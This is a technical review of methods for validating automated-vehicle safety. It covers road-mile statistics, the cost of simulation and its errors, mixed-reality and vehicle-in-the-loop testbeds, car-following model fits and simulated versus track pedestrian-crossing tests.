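### Why road driving alone does not scale

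Suppose that a vehicle has a constant rate of *r* fatal crashes per mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is

*(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).*

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, the vehicle has to drive so far that a rate of *r* would produce a spotless record no more than 5% of the time:

*e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r.*

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates that automated vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles (440 million kilometres) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

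Even that assumes no deaths. If one occurs, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would require 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years for the same fleet.

Less serious events require less test driving because they are more common. Americans reported 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so the *3/r* rule gives 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. The fleet of 100 cars could drive those distances in about two months and one month. Road driving can therefore provide useful evidence about ordinary crashes. But a low crash rate does not prove a low death rate, since a vehicle might avoid minor collisions and still handle a few high-speed situations badly.

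A larger fleet would take less time, with 2,000 cars covering 275 million miles in about seven and a half months. But putting 2,000 cars on the road is hardly a test before release. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same, yet if the developer updates the software every few weeks, most of the miles will have been driven on outdated versions.

One objection to the calculation is that it treats the car as a complete unknown. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list in December 2025, points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. Suppose a car's fatality rate must be either a tenth of the human rate or twice that rate. If earlier evidence makes the two equally likely, 142 million miles without a death raise the probability of the lower rate to 95%. If earlier evidence puts that probability at 90%,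 36 million miles are enough. Simulation and track tests can supply this evidence, provided that they are trustworthy. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* still considers strong claims hard to prove, because the conclusion depends heavily on the initial confidence.

Another response is to select test cases more carefully. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (April 2026) estimates that traditional methods could take decades or hundreds of millions of miles to cover the situations a vehicle may meet. Feng Guo and colleagues at the university randomly selected about 300,000 segments, covering 31,000 miles, from recordings of 33 million miles of human driving. They then narrowed these down to a small set of test cases that represents both everyday driving and dangerous moments.

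The results have to be weighted because dangerous segments are tested more often than they occur in normal driving. If they make up 1% of driving but half of the tests, each dangerous result should count for 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each ordinary one for 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted average then describes normal driving, even though half of the tests cover the cases that matter most. The Virginia Tech researchers also compare the automated vehicle with human drivers in the same situations, which is fairer than using national averages when the vehicle operates only in easy areas. But recordings of human drivers may contain few examples of mistakes that only an automated vehicle would make.

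### When cheap tests become expensive

The 10 cents per simulated result in the earlier example covers only computing. Suppose 2% of the tests end in a false alarm, and an engineer costing $100 an hour needs four hours to trace each one to the simulator. Ten thousand tests then produce 200 false alarms and 800 hours of work, or 20 weeks for one person. This work adds $8 to the cost of each test, 80 times the computing cost.

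The point at which simulation becomes cheaper than track testing rises only from 550 results to about 560. The effect is much greater in a large programme, where the cost of 100,000 simulated tests rises from $260,000 to $1.06 million. Testing also becomes less agile, because an overnight run does not give usable results the next morning if engineers need weeks to sort the failures. They may also start to dismiss real failures as simulator errors.

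Running more tests does not correct an error that all of them share. Suppose a car fails 5% of real crossings but only 3% of simulated ones, because the simulator makes dark clothing too easy to detect. The 95% margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points after 100 simulated tests, 0.33 after 10,000 and 0.03 after a million, but the estimate converges on 3% instead of 5%.

Real tests of the same scenes can reveal such an error. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use *n* scenes with both a real and a simulated result and *k* more scenes with only a simulated one. They start with the average of the real results, then adjust it according to whether the *n* scenes were easier or harder than the others in simulation. A constant error in the simulator cancels out because the adjustment uses only differences between simulated results. At best, the variance of the estimate, a measure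 of its statistical uncertainty, falls to

*1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)*

of what it would be with the real tests alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. However large *k* becomes, the fraction cannot fall below 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of simulations is worth only a third more real tests. With a correlation of 0.9, it is worth about five times as many.

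Luo and colleagues measured how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and 138 real drives plus 781 additional simulations gave as precise an average as 807 real drives would have. In their experiment with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 additional simulations barely reduced the amount of real testing needed. They note that their method estimates averages and may miss rare dangerous outcomes. The method also assumes that the test scenes are a fair sample of the conditions the vehicle will meet, which is seldom true of deliberately difficult scenarios.

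### Miniature roads

Mixed reality on a full-size track still requires a car, a crew and a large site. Li and colleagues at City University of Hong Kong tried to avoid those costs by building a miniature platform, *MMRHP*. They describe a three-way trade-off between physical realism, scalability and cost, and consider miniature mixed reality a good compromise. Collisions cause little damage and endanger nobody, and the model town fits in a room.

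The platform measures the model car's position to within about 10 millimetres and has a delay of about 45 milliseconds. The researchers added further delay and found that the driving software's performance dropped sharply when the extra delay reached 40 milliseconds. Repeating this experiment with a full-size car would take far more space and supervision.

*A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boston University testbed that combines small robots with vehicles simulated in CARLA. One computer runs both the simulator and the software that coordinates the traffic. Through a web page, a remote user can choose the number of real and simulated vehicles, set their routes, upload a control program and download the results. Remote access could improve agility for groups without their own laboratory, and users can add simulated vehicles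 when there are no more robots.

The savings reduce realism. The Boston robots carry cameras and lidar, but they drive using camera and lidar data from their virtual copies in CARLA. In the terms used here, that makes the platform a small ViL system, and Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that ViL does not capture real sensor noise or changes in light. Cameras around the room also supply the robots' positions, so the tests do not cover localisation. Li and colleagues describe another platform where the model cars work out their own positions. That is more realistic, but without an independent record of the true positions, testers cannot easily tell a planning error from a localisation error.

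Small-scale cars magnify positioning errors and distort braking. Earlier platforms in Li and colleagues' comparison use cars between 1/14 and 1/25 of full size. At 1/18 scale, a positioning error of 10 millimetres corresponds to 18 centimetres on a real street, compared with about 1 centimetre for good satellite positioning. Braking is harder to imitate because tyre grip does not shrink with the car. A 1/18-scale model driving at 1 metre per second represents a car at 65 km/h. If both brake at 8 m/s², the real car needs about 20 metres to stop, while the model stops in 6 centimetres, equivalent to 1.1 metres at full size. Unless the software limits the model's braking to about 0.44 m/s², the model will stop in time for pedestrians whom the real car would hit.

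## The Waterloo comparison of four test modes

*Modes of Automated Driving System Scenario Testing*, published in April 2020 by Michał Antkiewicz, Krzysztof Czarnecki and five colleagues, was an early attempt to compare test modes on criteria like these. The University of Waterloo and AAA ran six scenario tests on the university's automated Lincoln, the UW Moose, with pedestrians, other vehicles and road debris. They used four modes: simulation, mixed reality, closed-course testing with real actors, and closed-course testing with surrogate actors.

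The team left out public roads because driving on them differs too much from a scenario test. "Real-world" testing in this study therefore means testing on a closed course, which is simpler than a public road.

*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) lists the study's eight criteria. Five are close to the ones used so far: realism, controllability, agility, scalability, and effort and cost. The other three are test safety, accuracy and precision, and whether the tester needs access to the driving system's internals. In engineering, accuracy usually means closeness to the intended value and precision means closeness between repeated results, so these correspond roughly to the mismatch and spread defined earlier. The last criterion matters to an organisation like AAA, which may want to test cars whose manufacturers do not share their software.

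### Two scenarios in four modes

The survey by Tang and colleagues names two of the study's scenarios, car following and a crossing with a surrogate pedestrian. Car following matters because crashes are common in this situation. *GeoScenario* (Queiroz, Berger and Czarnecki, 2019) cites American crash data in which the most frequent type of crash, at 20%, is a vehicle running into one that is slowing down ahead of it.

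GeoScenario is the Waterloo researchers' language for writing scenarios, and their simulator, WISE Sim, can run its scripts. A script sets the paths and speeds of the other vehicles and the pedestrians, but gives the subject vehicle only a starting point and one or more goals, so the driving system has to decide how to drive between them. According to the GeoScenario documentation, a trigger can fire at a location, after a set time or when a condition becomes true.

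The choice of trigger affects how comparable the modes are. In GeoScenario, the subject vehicle always starts from a parked position. Suppose the real car pulls away at 1.5 m/s² and its simulated copy at 2 m/s². If the lead vehicle sets off after five seconds, the real car has covered 18.8 metres and the copy 25 metres, so the real car begins the test with a gap more than 6 metres longer. If the lead vehicle sets off when the subject vehicle has travelled 20 metres, the gap is the same in both modes, but the real car is moving at 28 km/h and the copy at 32 km/h. A longer run-up, in which both reach the same steady speed, removes most of this difference.

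The table shows the usual arrangement on a closed course and, for the other two modes, the arrangement described on the university's pages about its simulator and car.

| Mode | Lead vehicle or pedestrian | Trigger | What the car perceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed course, real actors | A human driver or a person on foot, following instructions | A radio call, a mark on the road or the person's own timing | The real actor |
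| Closed course, surrogate actors | A soft car or a dummy on a moving platform | A radio signal when the subject vehicle reaches a set position | A physical imitation of the actor |
| Simulation | A computer model on a scripted path | The simulated car's position, the time or a condition | Simulated sensor data or a list of simulated objects |
| Mixed reality | The same computer model, running on board the real car | The real car's measured position, the time or a condition | The real surroundings, with the simulated actor added |

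The six tests probably did not all run in all four modes, because a real person could not safely replace the dummy in the crossing test. The survey's name for that test includes the surrogate, which also suggests that the physical version used a dummy.

In simulation, the tester can choose how much of the perception software to include. The University of Waterloo lists simulated versions of two lidar models and three cameras. It also shows a simpler method, in which WISE Sim takes the true positions of other road users and adds a perception delay, a limited range and gaps where one object hides another. The simulated car has 14 degrees of freedom, meaning the model calculates 14 independent movements, including those of the suspension.

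In mixed reality, the simulated actor joins the real ones in the car's tracker, so the real camera image shows an empty road where the virtual lead vehicle should be. Part of the driving software may therefore not detect the virtual vehicle. University of Waterloo's *Software* describes a later version of the car, in which one planner uses tracked objects to choose the manoeuvre. A second planner works out the exact path from an occupancy grid, a map of blocked and free ground calculated from lidar data. A virtual car that exists only in the tracker would affect the choice of manoeuvre but would not appear in the grid unless the simulator also altered the lidar data.

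Road debris could be a harder case. An object detector trained on vehicles and people may not recognise a fallen plank, and the real car might avoid it only because it appears in the grid. Adding a virtual plank to the tracker would then test a part of the software that a real plank never reaches. *Modes of Automated Driving System Scenario Testing* discusses several ways of mixing real and simulated data, and the choice could determine whether a mixed-reality test shows how the car would respond to real debris.

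Pedestrian-crossing tests are more sensitive than car-following tests to shortcuts in simulated detection. If the real detector needs 0.2 seconds to register an actor and the simulation skips this delay, a car travelling at 50 km/h starts to brake 2.8 metres earlier than it would with the real detector. When the car is following another at a two-second gap, or about 28 metres, this error is a tenth of the gap and will seldom change the test result. But if the real car would brake one metre too late to avoid a pedestrian, the same error turns a failure into a pass. A mode that is realistic enough for car following may therefore be inadequate for pedestrian tests.

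### The ranking and how firm it is

Tang and colleagues summarise real-world testing as the most realistic mode, but more expensive than simulation and less agile, scalable and controllable. They place mixed reality between the two. They do not rank the modes on safety, accuracy and precision, or access to internals. Their summary also treats real-world testing as a single category, without separating real actors from surrogates.

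*Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022), which analyses proving-ground tests from the BRAVE project, similarly describes fidelity as rising from ViL to closed tracks while complexity grows and efficiency falls. This supports the general trend, but a second team's assessment of advantages and disadvantages is weaker support than a second set of measurements would be.

It is less clear how far the Waterloo team measured the differences. The survey calls the comparison quantitative and mentions two scenarios, but reports no figures. The paper's abstract covers six scenarios and describes advantages and disadvantages drawn from both data and experience. Steimle and colleagues likewise attribute the strengths and weaknesses to the team's experience of running the tests. These accounts are compatible if the team measured some differences, perhaps in two of the scenarios, and judged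 the rest from experience. The team may also have expressed its judgements as scores, which would be quantitative only in a loose sense.

It is safest to treat the result as a ranking. It does not show whether mixed reality is almost as realistic as a track test or only slightly better than simulation, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to pay for it. Lambertenghi and colleagues later measured such differences directly, on a small model car.

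The study ends with twelve recommendations for choosing among the four modes. Steimle and colleagues consider them useful for assigning tests by hand but too general for assigning large numbers of tests automatically. They quote the study's overall advice that "an effective verification and validation approach will use a mix of the modes".

### Which rankings would hold for another team

Some of the ranking follows from how the modes work. Simulation will always be the safest and the easiest to change and scale, because it needs no real car, dummy or track.

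The design of each test mode also determines how much access it needs to the car's internals, but this ranks the modes in a different order. A closed-course test with physical actors needs no access. Simulation needs a copy of the driving software that runs outside the car, and mixed reality needs a way into the car's live data. An outside tester with an unmodified production car may be unable to use either, so for that tester mixed reality is not a compromise between simulation and closed-course testing.

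The cost ranking depends on the number of tests. We can add mixed reality to the earlier invented prices for the pedestrian crossing on a closed course and in simulation by assuming that it costs $150,000 to set up and $200 per result. The setup price covers simulated actors but not a model of the car's motion, which mixed reality doesn't need.

| Results | Closed course | Mixed reality | Simulation |
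|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $70,000 | $170,000 | $250,010 |
| 550 | $250,000 | $260,000 | $250,055 |
| 10,000 | $4,030,000 | $2,150,000 | $251,000 |

Mixed reality ranks second in cost at both 100 and 10,000 results, while the closed course and simulation swap ranks. At 550 results, mixed reality is the most expensive of the three, but it would be the cheapest, at $210,000, if its set-up cost fell to $100,000. Steimle and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier chart for choosing test methods, which implied that costs always rise from simulated elements to physical imitations to real ones.

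Six scenarios with ten runs each would produce only 60 results, and at these prices a closed course would be by far the cheapest way to get them. A university laboratory that already owns a simulator may still find simulation cheaper, because it pays only for the extra runs, while a newcomer would have to pay for the simulator too. Agility also depends on what a team already has. The university's simulator can run without a display as part of the automatic checks on new software, which is convenient for a team that wrote both the simulator and the driving system. Someone who has to connect an unfamiliar driving system to an unfamiliar simulator might be able to start sooner on a track.

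Controllability depends heavily on equipment. A human driver in the lead car varies more from run to run than a driving robot, and NHTSA had trouble running tests with five actors even with robots. Simulation is not always the most controllable mode, as Drechsler and colleagues found with their unsynchronized simulator.

A test mode's realism depends partly on its design and partly on its equipment. Track testing and mixed reality use a real car, so they will always have an advantage over simulation in reproducing its motion, including how it brakes. The advantage in sensor data is less certain to last. WISE Sim uses Unreal Engine 4.21, a game engine that predates the use of neural networks or Gaussian splatting to rebuild streets from recordings. In the Munich experiment by Jannussi and colleagues, splatting images removed the false alarms. Such images might have changed the Waterloo results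 less if the car already relied mainly on lidar to detect objects, as its later version does.

Mixed reality has also changed. Waabi's *Mixed Reality Testing Pushes the Boundaries of AV Safety* describes a system that alters the truck's sensor data to add actors and change the lighting and environmental conditions. If it works as described, a tester could try a night-time crossing at noon, which isn't possible by adding objects to a tracker. In a simulated downpour, however, the tyres would still be on a dry road, so the braking distance could be misleading even if the sensor data were realistic.

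A test that mixes real and simulated parts does not necessarily fall between simulation and real-world testing in realism. Joining the parts introduces a delay that shifts a virtual pedestrian relative to the real kerb. A poorly synchronized mixed-reality test could therefore give a less accurate result than a good simulation, even though more of its components are real.

A larger difficulty is that the study had only one car and one simulator. Steimle and colleagues argue that the name of a test method is not enough to judge how well a particular set-up performs. For example, a software-in-the-loop test can model the two wheels on each axle as one or model all four wheels, and one model may be valid for a test where the other is not. Borg and colleagues compared two simulators of the same mode and got different results. With a single example of each mode, a team cannot tell whether a weakness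 belongs to simulation in general or to its own simulator.

The lab also developed the driving software and the simulator. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* warns that with every test method, developers who know the conditions in advance may overfit, tuning a system to its tests without improving it elsewhere. If the Waterloo researchers did most of their tuning in WISE Sim, their car would tend to perform better there than on the track. Some of the apparent gap in realism would then be due to the tuning, and a car that was never tuned in the simulator might show a smaller gap.

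## Car following in simulation, with a vehicle in the loop and on the track

Car following was one of the tests in the Waterloo comparison, and other teams have measured it closely enough to put some numbers beside the ranking. The subject vehicle drives behind a leader and tries to keep a gap of

*s₀ + h·v,*

where *v* is its own speed, *s₀* is the gap it leaves when both vehicles stand still, and *h* is a time gap. With *s₀* = 2 metres and *h* = 1 second, the gap at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) is 27 metres.

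Many production cars do this with adaptive cruise control, and most published measurements come from them rather than from fully automated vehicles. A simple controller sets

*acceleration = k_v × (leader's speed − own speed) + k_s × (actual gap − desired gap).*

*Unveiling Traffic Wave of Linear Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) fits a rule of this kind to recordings of a commercial car and finds *k_v* of about 0.46 per second, *k_s* of about 0.31 per second squared and a time gap of 1.09 seconds. If a car with these values is 2 metres too close to a leader driving 1 metre per second slower, it brakes at about 1.1 m/s², of which about 0.5 comes from the speed difference and 0.6 from the short gap.

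Four quantities are useful for comparing the same following test in two modes:

- Gap error is the difference between the gaps at the same moment.
- Speed error is the difference between the subject vehicle's speeds at the same moment.
- Reaction delay is the time from the leader's braking to the subject vehicle's braking.
- Minimum time to collision is the smallest value that the gap divided by the closing speed reaches during the run.

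Researchers often give gap and speed errors as percentages, which can mislead because some divide the error by the range of values and others by the value itself. If the gap varies between 28 and 32 metres and the typical error is 0.6 metres, the error is 15% of the range but about 2% of the gap.

### How a short delay uses up the gap

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 27 metres apart, when the leader brakes to a standstill at 8 m/s². The subject vehicle also brakes at 8 m/s², but later. Both cars need the same distance to stop once they are braking, so the gap shrinks by the distance the subject vehicle covers during its reaction delay.

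If the simulated car takes 0.8 seconds to react, it uses up 20 metres and stops 7 metres behind the leader. Now suppose that the real brakes need another 0.3 seconds to build up force, which the simulator leaves out. The real car uses up a further

25 × 0.3 = 7.5 metres,

and hits the leader at about 10 km/h. The simulated pass is a case of false confidence.

A delay of this size is realistic. In *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic*, Ard, Guo and colleagues (2020) allowed 0.275 seconds for the combined lag of the acceleration controller, actuators and engine or brakes in their test cars. Drechsler and colleagues measured 0.225 seconds in theirs.

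The same delay has little effect in gentle driving. When the leader slows without stopping, the extra loss of gap is the delay multiplied by the change in speed. Slowing from 25 to 20 metres per second shortens the gap by an extra 1.5 metres, compared with 7.5 metres for a full stop. A simulator that omits the delay can match hours of ordinary following and still give the wrong result in an emergency stop.

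### Models fitted to production cars

Manufacturers keep their cruise-control software secret. As *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) explains, researchers can only infer its logic from measured driving data. They choose a formula for car following and adjust its constants until the simulated car moves like the real one.

*Car-Following Characteristics of Adaptive Cruise Control from Empirical Data* (2020) studied a commercial system in real traffic. Researchers at the Virginia Transportation Research Council adapted the intelligent driver model, a widely used formula, to the design standards for cruise control and fitted it to the car's speed and distance data. In severe braking tests, the car braked less hard than the model predicted. This error is dangerous because the simulated car would stop in situations where the real one might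 not. A different model, built into the traffic simulator Vissim, matched the car when it accelerated on a clear road, but that is an easier test because there is no vehicle ahead to follow.

He, Montanino and colleagues (2021) made a larger comparison in *Physics-augmented models to simulate commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems*, using measurements from the AstaZero proving ground in Sweden. In seven drives, an Audi, a BMW, a Mercedes and a Tesla drove in a line behind another Audi. Instruments recorded speed to within 0.02 metres per second and position to within 2 centimetres. The researchers fitted 90 models to each following car in each drive. These combined five basic formulas with different assumptions about delays, vehicle motion and limits on acceleration.

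Adding a delay in perception improved all five formulas. The largest gain was for Gipps' model, in which the car chooses a speed that would let it stop safely if the leader braked suddenly. Its median error fell by about 11%, from 14.7% above that of the best of the 90 models to 2.7% above it. In most cases, adding a lag in the car's response to commands instead helped about as much, and including both brought little further benefit. It is therefore hard to tell from the recordings whether a car reacts late because of its radar or its brakes, which a tester would need to know before replacing one of them with a simulation.

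He and colleagues then used the constants fitted to a car in one drive to simulate the same car in another. Each model went through 168 of these simulations. No real car had crashed in any of the drives, but the simulated cars did:

| Model | Crashes in 168 simulations |
|---|---|
| Intelligent driver model, all 18 versions | 0 |
| Gipps' model, basic version | 10 |
| Linear controller with the gap rule *s₀ + h·v*, basic version | 34 |
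| The same controller with a perception delay | 49 |
| Worst of the 90 models | 83 |

All these crashes are false alarms. The perception delay made the linear controller fit the original drives better but also made the simulated car crash more often in new ones. A close fit to one drive is therefore weak evidence that a model will predict the next one well.

A manufacturer would have less trouble than these researchers because it can run its own software in a software-in-the-loop (SiL) test instead of guessing the control rule. It would still need models of the sensors, engine and brakes. He and colleagues' results show how much small delays in those parts matter.

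### The same car behind a real leader and a recorded one

Vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) testing removes the need for a model of the car. *PG-Based Vehicle-In-the-Loop Simulation for System Development and Consistency Validation* (Son, Ha and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a track test. An automated Hyundai Kona followed a Hyundai Sonata along 320 metres of winding road at K-City, a South Korean test site, while satellite positioning recorded the Sonata's movements. The researchers then took the Kona to an open area of the proving ground, where it followed a virtual car that repeated the Sonata's recorded movements on a virtual copy of the road.

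In one scenario, the Sonata drove itself at a steady 30 km/h. In the other, a person drove it at 30 to 40 km/h. Both ended with a sudden stop that triggered the Kona's emergency braking. The researchers ran each scenario five times with the virtual leader and compared the results with the track test.

The typical difference, as a percentage of each quantity's range, was about 2% for the distance to the leader, 1% for speed (roughly 0.4 km/h) and 3% for acceleration. Peak braking differed by an average of 6% in the first scenario and 3% in the second. Emergency braking began at a similar time in both modes.

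The agreement is good, but the conditions favoured it. The virtual sensor supplied an object list, and the researchers had derived the noise in it from the real sensor's errors in the track tests, so part of the match in sensor data was built in. The speeds were also low. A 6% difference in braking throughout a stop at 8 m/s² would change the stopping distance by about 0.3 metres at 30 km/h but 2.5 metres at 90 km/h.

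Son and colleagues did not run the scenarios in pure simulation, so their results cannot show how much accuracy the real car added. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a small model car and measured smaller speed errors with a vehicle in the loop than in simulation.

### Real cars in virtual traffic

A virtual leader also allows experiments that would otherwise need dozens of drivers on a track. At Clemson University, Ard and colleagues fitted a petrol-engined Mazda and an electric Nissan with motors to work the pedals and steering wheel. Each car drove laps of a long, narrow test track as part of a simulated line of 74 vehicles. The car and the simulator sent each other position data ten times a second, and the simulated drivers behind the real car reacted to it.

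The researchers wanted to know whether a controller that anticipates the leader's movements would save energy. They compared it with two formulas for human driving, both of which they had tuned to resemble real drivers. The Mazda gave these results:

| Controller | Average gap | Fuel used |
|---|---|---|
| Wiedemann model of a human driver | 28 m | 2.56 litres |
| Intelligent driver model of a human driver | 59 m | 2.17 litres |
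| Anticipating controller, no contact with the leader | 37 m | 2.24 litres |
| Anticipating controller that receives the leader's plans | 28 m | 1.98 litres |

The best controller used 23% less fuel than the Wiedemann model but only 9% less than the intelligent driver model. The estimated saving therefore depended heavily on which model simulated the human driver, even though the car, engine and road were real. The intelligent driver model kept its fuel use low by leaving gaps so long that Ard and colleagues considered it unacceptable for traffic flow.

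Under the Wiedemann model's hard acceleration, the real engine burned a much richer mixture of fuel and air, which made it less efficient. A simple fuel model could have missed this effect. But the team did not repeat the experiment in real traffic, so it shows what ViL testing can measure, not how accurately it predicts driving on a road.

A chassis dynamometer, on which the car's wheels turn rollers, takes up even less space. In *Experimental Evaluation of Longitudinal Control for Automated Vehicles through Vehicle-in-the-Loop Testing*, Di Russo, Iliev and colleagues (2020) used one to make a 2017 Toyota follow a virtual vehicle. They compared the car's energy consumption under its standard control software and under an improved version. Dynamometers suit energy measurements because weather and traffic do not interfere.

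All these experiments need a way to make the car detect the leader. In an ordinary production car, that means feeding false input to its factory-fitted sensors. *Testing of ADAS Functions on a Steerable ViL Full Vehicle Test Bench* (Rautenberg, Piecha and colleagues, 2026) describes a Ford Kuga that IPG Automotive equipped for this purpose. IPG sells the simulation software and hardware used in the project and employs two of the article's four authors.

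For outdoor tests, the equipment bypasses the Kuga's radar and sends a list of virtual objects over the car's data network. A second camera, identical to the car's own, films a screen in the boot. Motion sensors measure how the car moves so that the simulator can update the scene. The Kuga's assistance functions can then respond to virtual traffic on an empty track.

The team later connected the same car to a test bench at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, with electric machines in place of its wheels. Using cruise control and lane keeping, the car followed a virtual leader whose speed varied. Emergency braking worked at 25 km/h, but the team did not try higher speeds because of the mechanical loads on the bench. Some functions could fail or not start, possibly because the car's body was not accelerating in the way its electronics were designed for. Rautenberg and colleagues conclude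 that the bench can validate production functions, but they give no error figures comparing the car-following test with track driving. Their experiment shows that the method is feasible, which is a weaker result than the agreement that Son and colleagues measured.

### People behind the automated car and at the wheel

An automated car in traffic also leads the driver behind it. In *Enhancing Safety in Mixed Traffic*, Wang, Pant and colleagues (2024) at the University of Waterloo studied how people follow a platoon, a closely spaced line of automated vehicles. They had only one automated vehicle, so they used mixed reality. The university's automated Lincoln followed a virtual car through simulated stop-and-go traffic, while a person drove a real Jeep behind the Lincoln. Six drivers each drove an 850-metre stretch of track twice.

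The virtual leader repeated its movements exactly in every run, which no human driver could have done. The Lincoln also followed it consistently, according to the University of Waterloo, so differences between runs came mainly from the Jeep's drivers. But those drivers could not see why the Lincoln stopped. On a real road, drivers often look past the car in front and start slowing when they see brake lights further ahead. The Jeep's drivers did not have that warning, so they may have reacted later than they would in a real queue.

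Ard and colleagues left human drivers out of their experiments for safety reasons. They suggest including drivers by either putting several real automated cars in front of the driver or giving the driver a mixed-reality headset. Using real cars would bring back much of the expense saved by the virtual lead car.

Wang and colleagues also tried to predict the Jeep's speed. Their first model, built from data on three people in a driving simulator, had a typical error of about 1.08 metres per second on two test runs from the track. Correcting the model with other track data reduced the error by 36%, to 0.69 metres per second. Some of the improvement probably came from closing the gap between simulator and track, but the reduction doesn't measure that gap alone, because the simulator drivers had also been solving algebra problems and driving at higher speeds.

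A headset introduces its own distortion. In *Comparing the Perception of Critical Longitudinal Distances*, Purucker, Rüger and colleagues asked 90 people to follow a car at 50 km/h with time gaps of 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 seconds and rate how dangerous each gap felt. Thirty used a moving driving simulator, thirty drove a car on a track, and thirty drove a car on a track while wearing an opaque headset that showed a virtual road.

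Shorter gaps felt more dangerous in all three settings. People with the headset gave significantly higher danger ratings than those in the simulator. In the researchers' statistical model, this difference was equivalent to shortening the gap by about 0.35 seconds, so a gap of 1.5 seconds with the headset felt roughly like 1.15 seconds in the simulator. Ratings tended to be lowest on the ordinary track, but the difference between track and simulator could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.15).

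The headset drivers felt real acceleration and braking, yet their judgements were further from those made on the track than the simulator drivers' judgements were. This result matters mainly for tests with human participants, because an automated vehicle does not feel endangered. It is still a measured case in which making one component real did not bring the outcome closer to reality.

### Whether following is easier to simulate than crossing

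There are good reasons to expect that it is. The gap between the cars and their two speeds describe most of a following test. The leader is usually in view from the start, so the result depends less on exactly when the follower detects it. Because the leader also has little need to react to the car behind, Son and colleagues could replay a recording of the Sonata without making the test unrealistic. A recorded pedestrian, by contrast, could not react to the car.

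The controller also corrects some of the simulator's errors. Suppose that a simulated car always accelerates by 0.1 m/s² less than its software commands. Without correction, it would fall 5 metres behind its intended position in ten seconds. With the fitted controller described earlier, the gap grows only until the controller asks for an extra 0.1 m/s², which happens when the car is

0.1 / 0.31 ≈ 0.3 metres

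too far back. The error then stops growing.

Car following involves few variables, but He and colleagues' simulations still produced false crashes. Some following tests are also hard for the car. For example, Drechsler and colleagues' car could not hold a steady speed behind a walking pedestrian.

The advantage also largely disappears in an emergency stop. Once the brakes are at full force, the controller cannot correct an error, so any delay the simulation omits or braking power it overstates directly changes the final gap. The outcome then depends on whether the car stops in time, as it does with a pedestrian. It is therefore reasonable to rely on simulation for steady following and gentle changes of speed sooner than for crossings. The case is much weaker for hard braking at motorway speed, because the direct comparison by Son and colleagues went no faster than about 40 km/h and the Virginia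 researchers found their model too optimistic about severe braking.

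## Pedestrian crossing: do simulated failures occur on the track?

A developer who finds a failure in simulation wants to know whether the real car would fail too. The car-following recordings could not show this because no real car crashed in them. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues searched for failures in a simulated pedestrian crossing, then staged the same tests with a real car and a dummy. The team came from two University of California campuses, AAA's northern California branch and LG, which made the simulator.

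### A pedestrian who stops halfway

The car was a Lincoln that ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The tests took place at GoMentum Station, a proving ground near San Francisco. The team built a digital twin of part of the site by driving around it with lidar and cameras and turning the data into a textured 3D model. The simulated and real cars used the same detailed map.

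In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road ahead. The pedestrian walks at 1 metre per second, stops partway, waits and then walks on. The researchers wrote this in Scenic, a programming language in which a tester can give a range instead of a fixed value. They varied three quantities:

- the delay between the car's first movement and the pedestrian's first step (7 to 15 seconds)
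- the distance the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 metres)
- the length of the wait (1 to 3 seconds).

They also wrote the safety condition in a formal notation:

*G (distance > 2.5 m),*

where *G* means "at every moment". The distance runs from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side 0.95 metres, so the condition allows a pedestrian straight ahead to be 40 centimetres from the bumper, but requires one beside the car to be 1.55 metres away. A car can therefore break it without coming close to a collision.

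A search program ran 1,294 versions of the crossing, and 2% of them broke the condition. In most of these failures, the pedestrian stopped after a short walk. No simple rule separated failures from passes, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed the problem.

The researchers picked seven tests for the track, two of which had failed in simulation. Three were marginal, meaning they had passed but had delays and distances close to those of failed tests. The other two were safe, with only passes around them. Because these labels depend on the neighbouring tests, a marginal test could have a larger minimum distance than a safe one.

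### The same crossings with a dummy

On the track, a motor and belt pulled a jointed dummy across the road on a low platform. The platform could stop and restart as the scenario required, but it could not start automatically when the car reached a certain point, so a tester started a countdown when the car moved off and launched the dummy by hand when it ended. Launching by hand allows timing errors that can reverse a test's result. About eight people spent half a day on the set-up and another half-day on the runs, which took 10 to 15 minutes each.

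| Test | Minimum distance in simulation | Minimum distances on the track | Track runs that broke the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Failing 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
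| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

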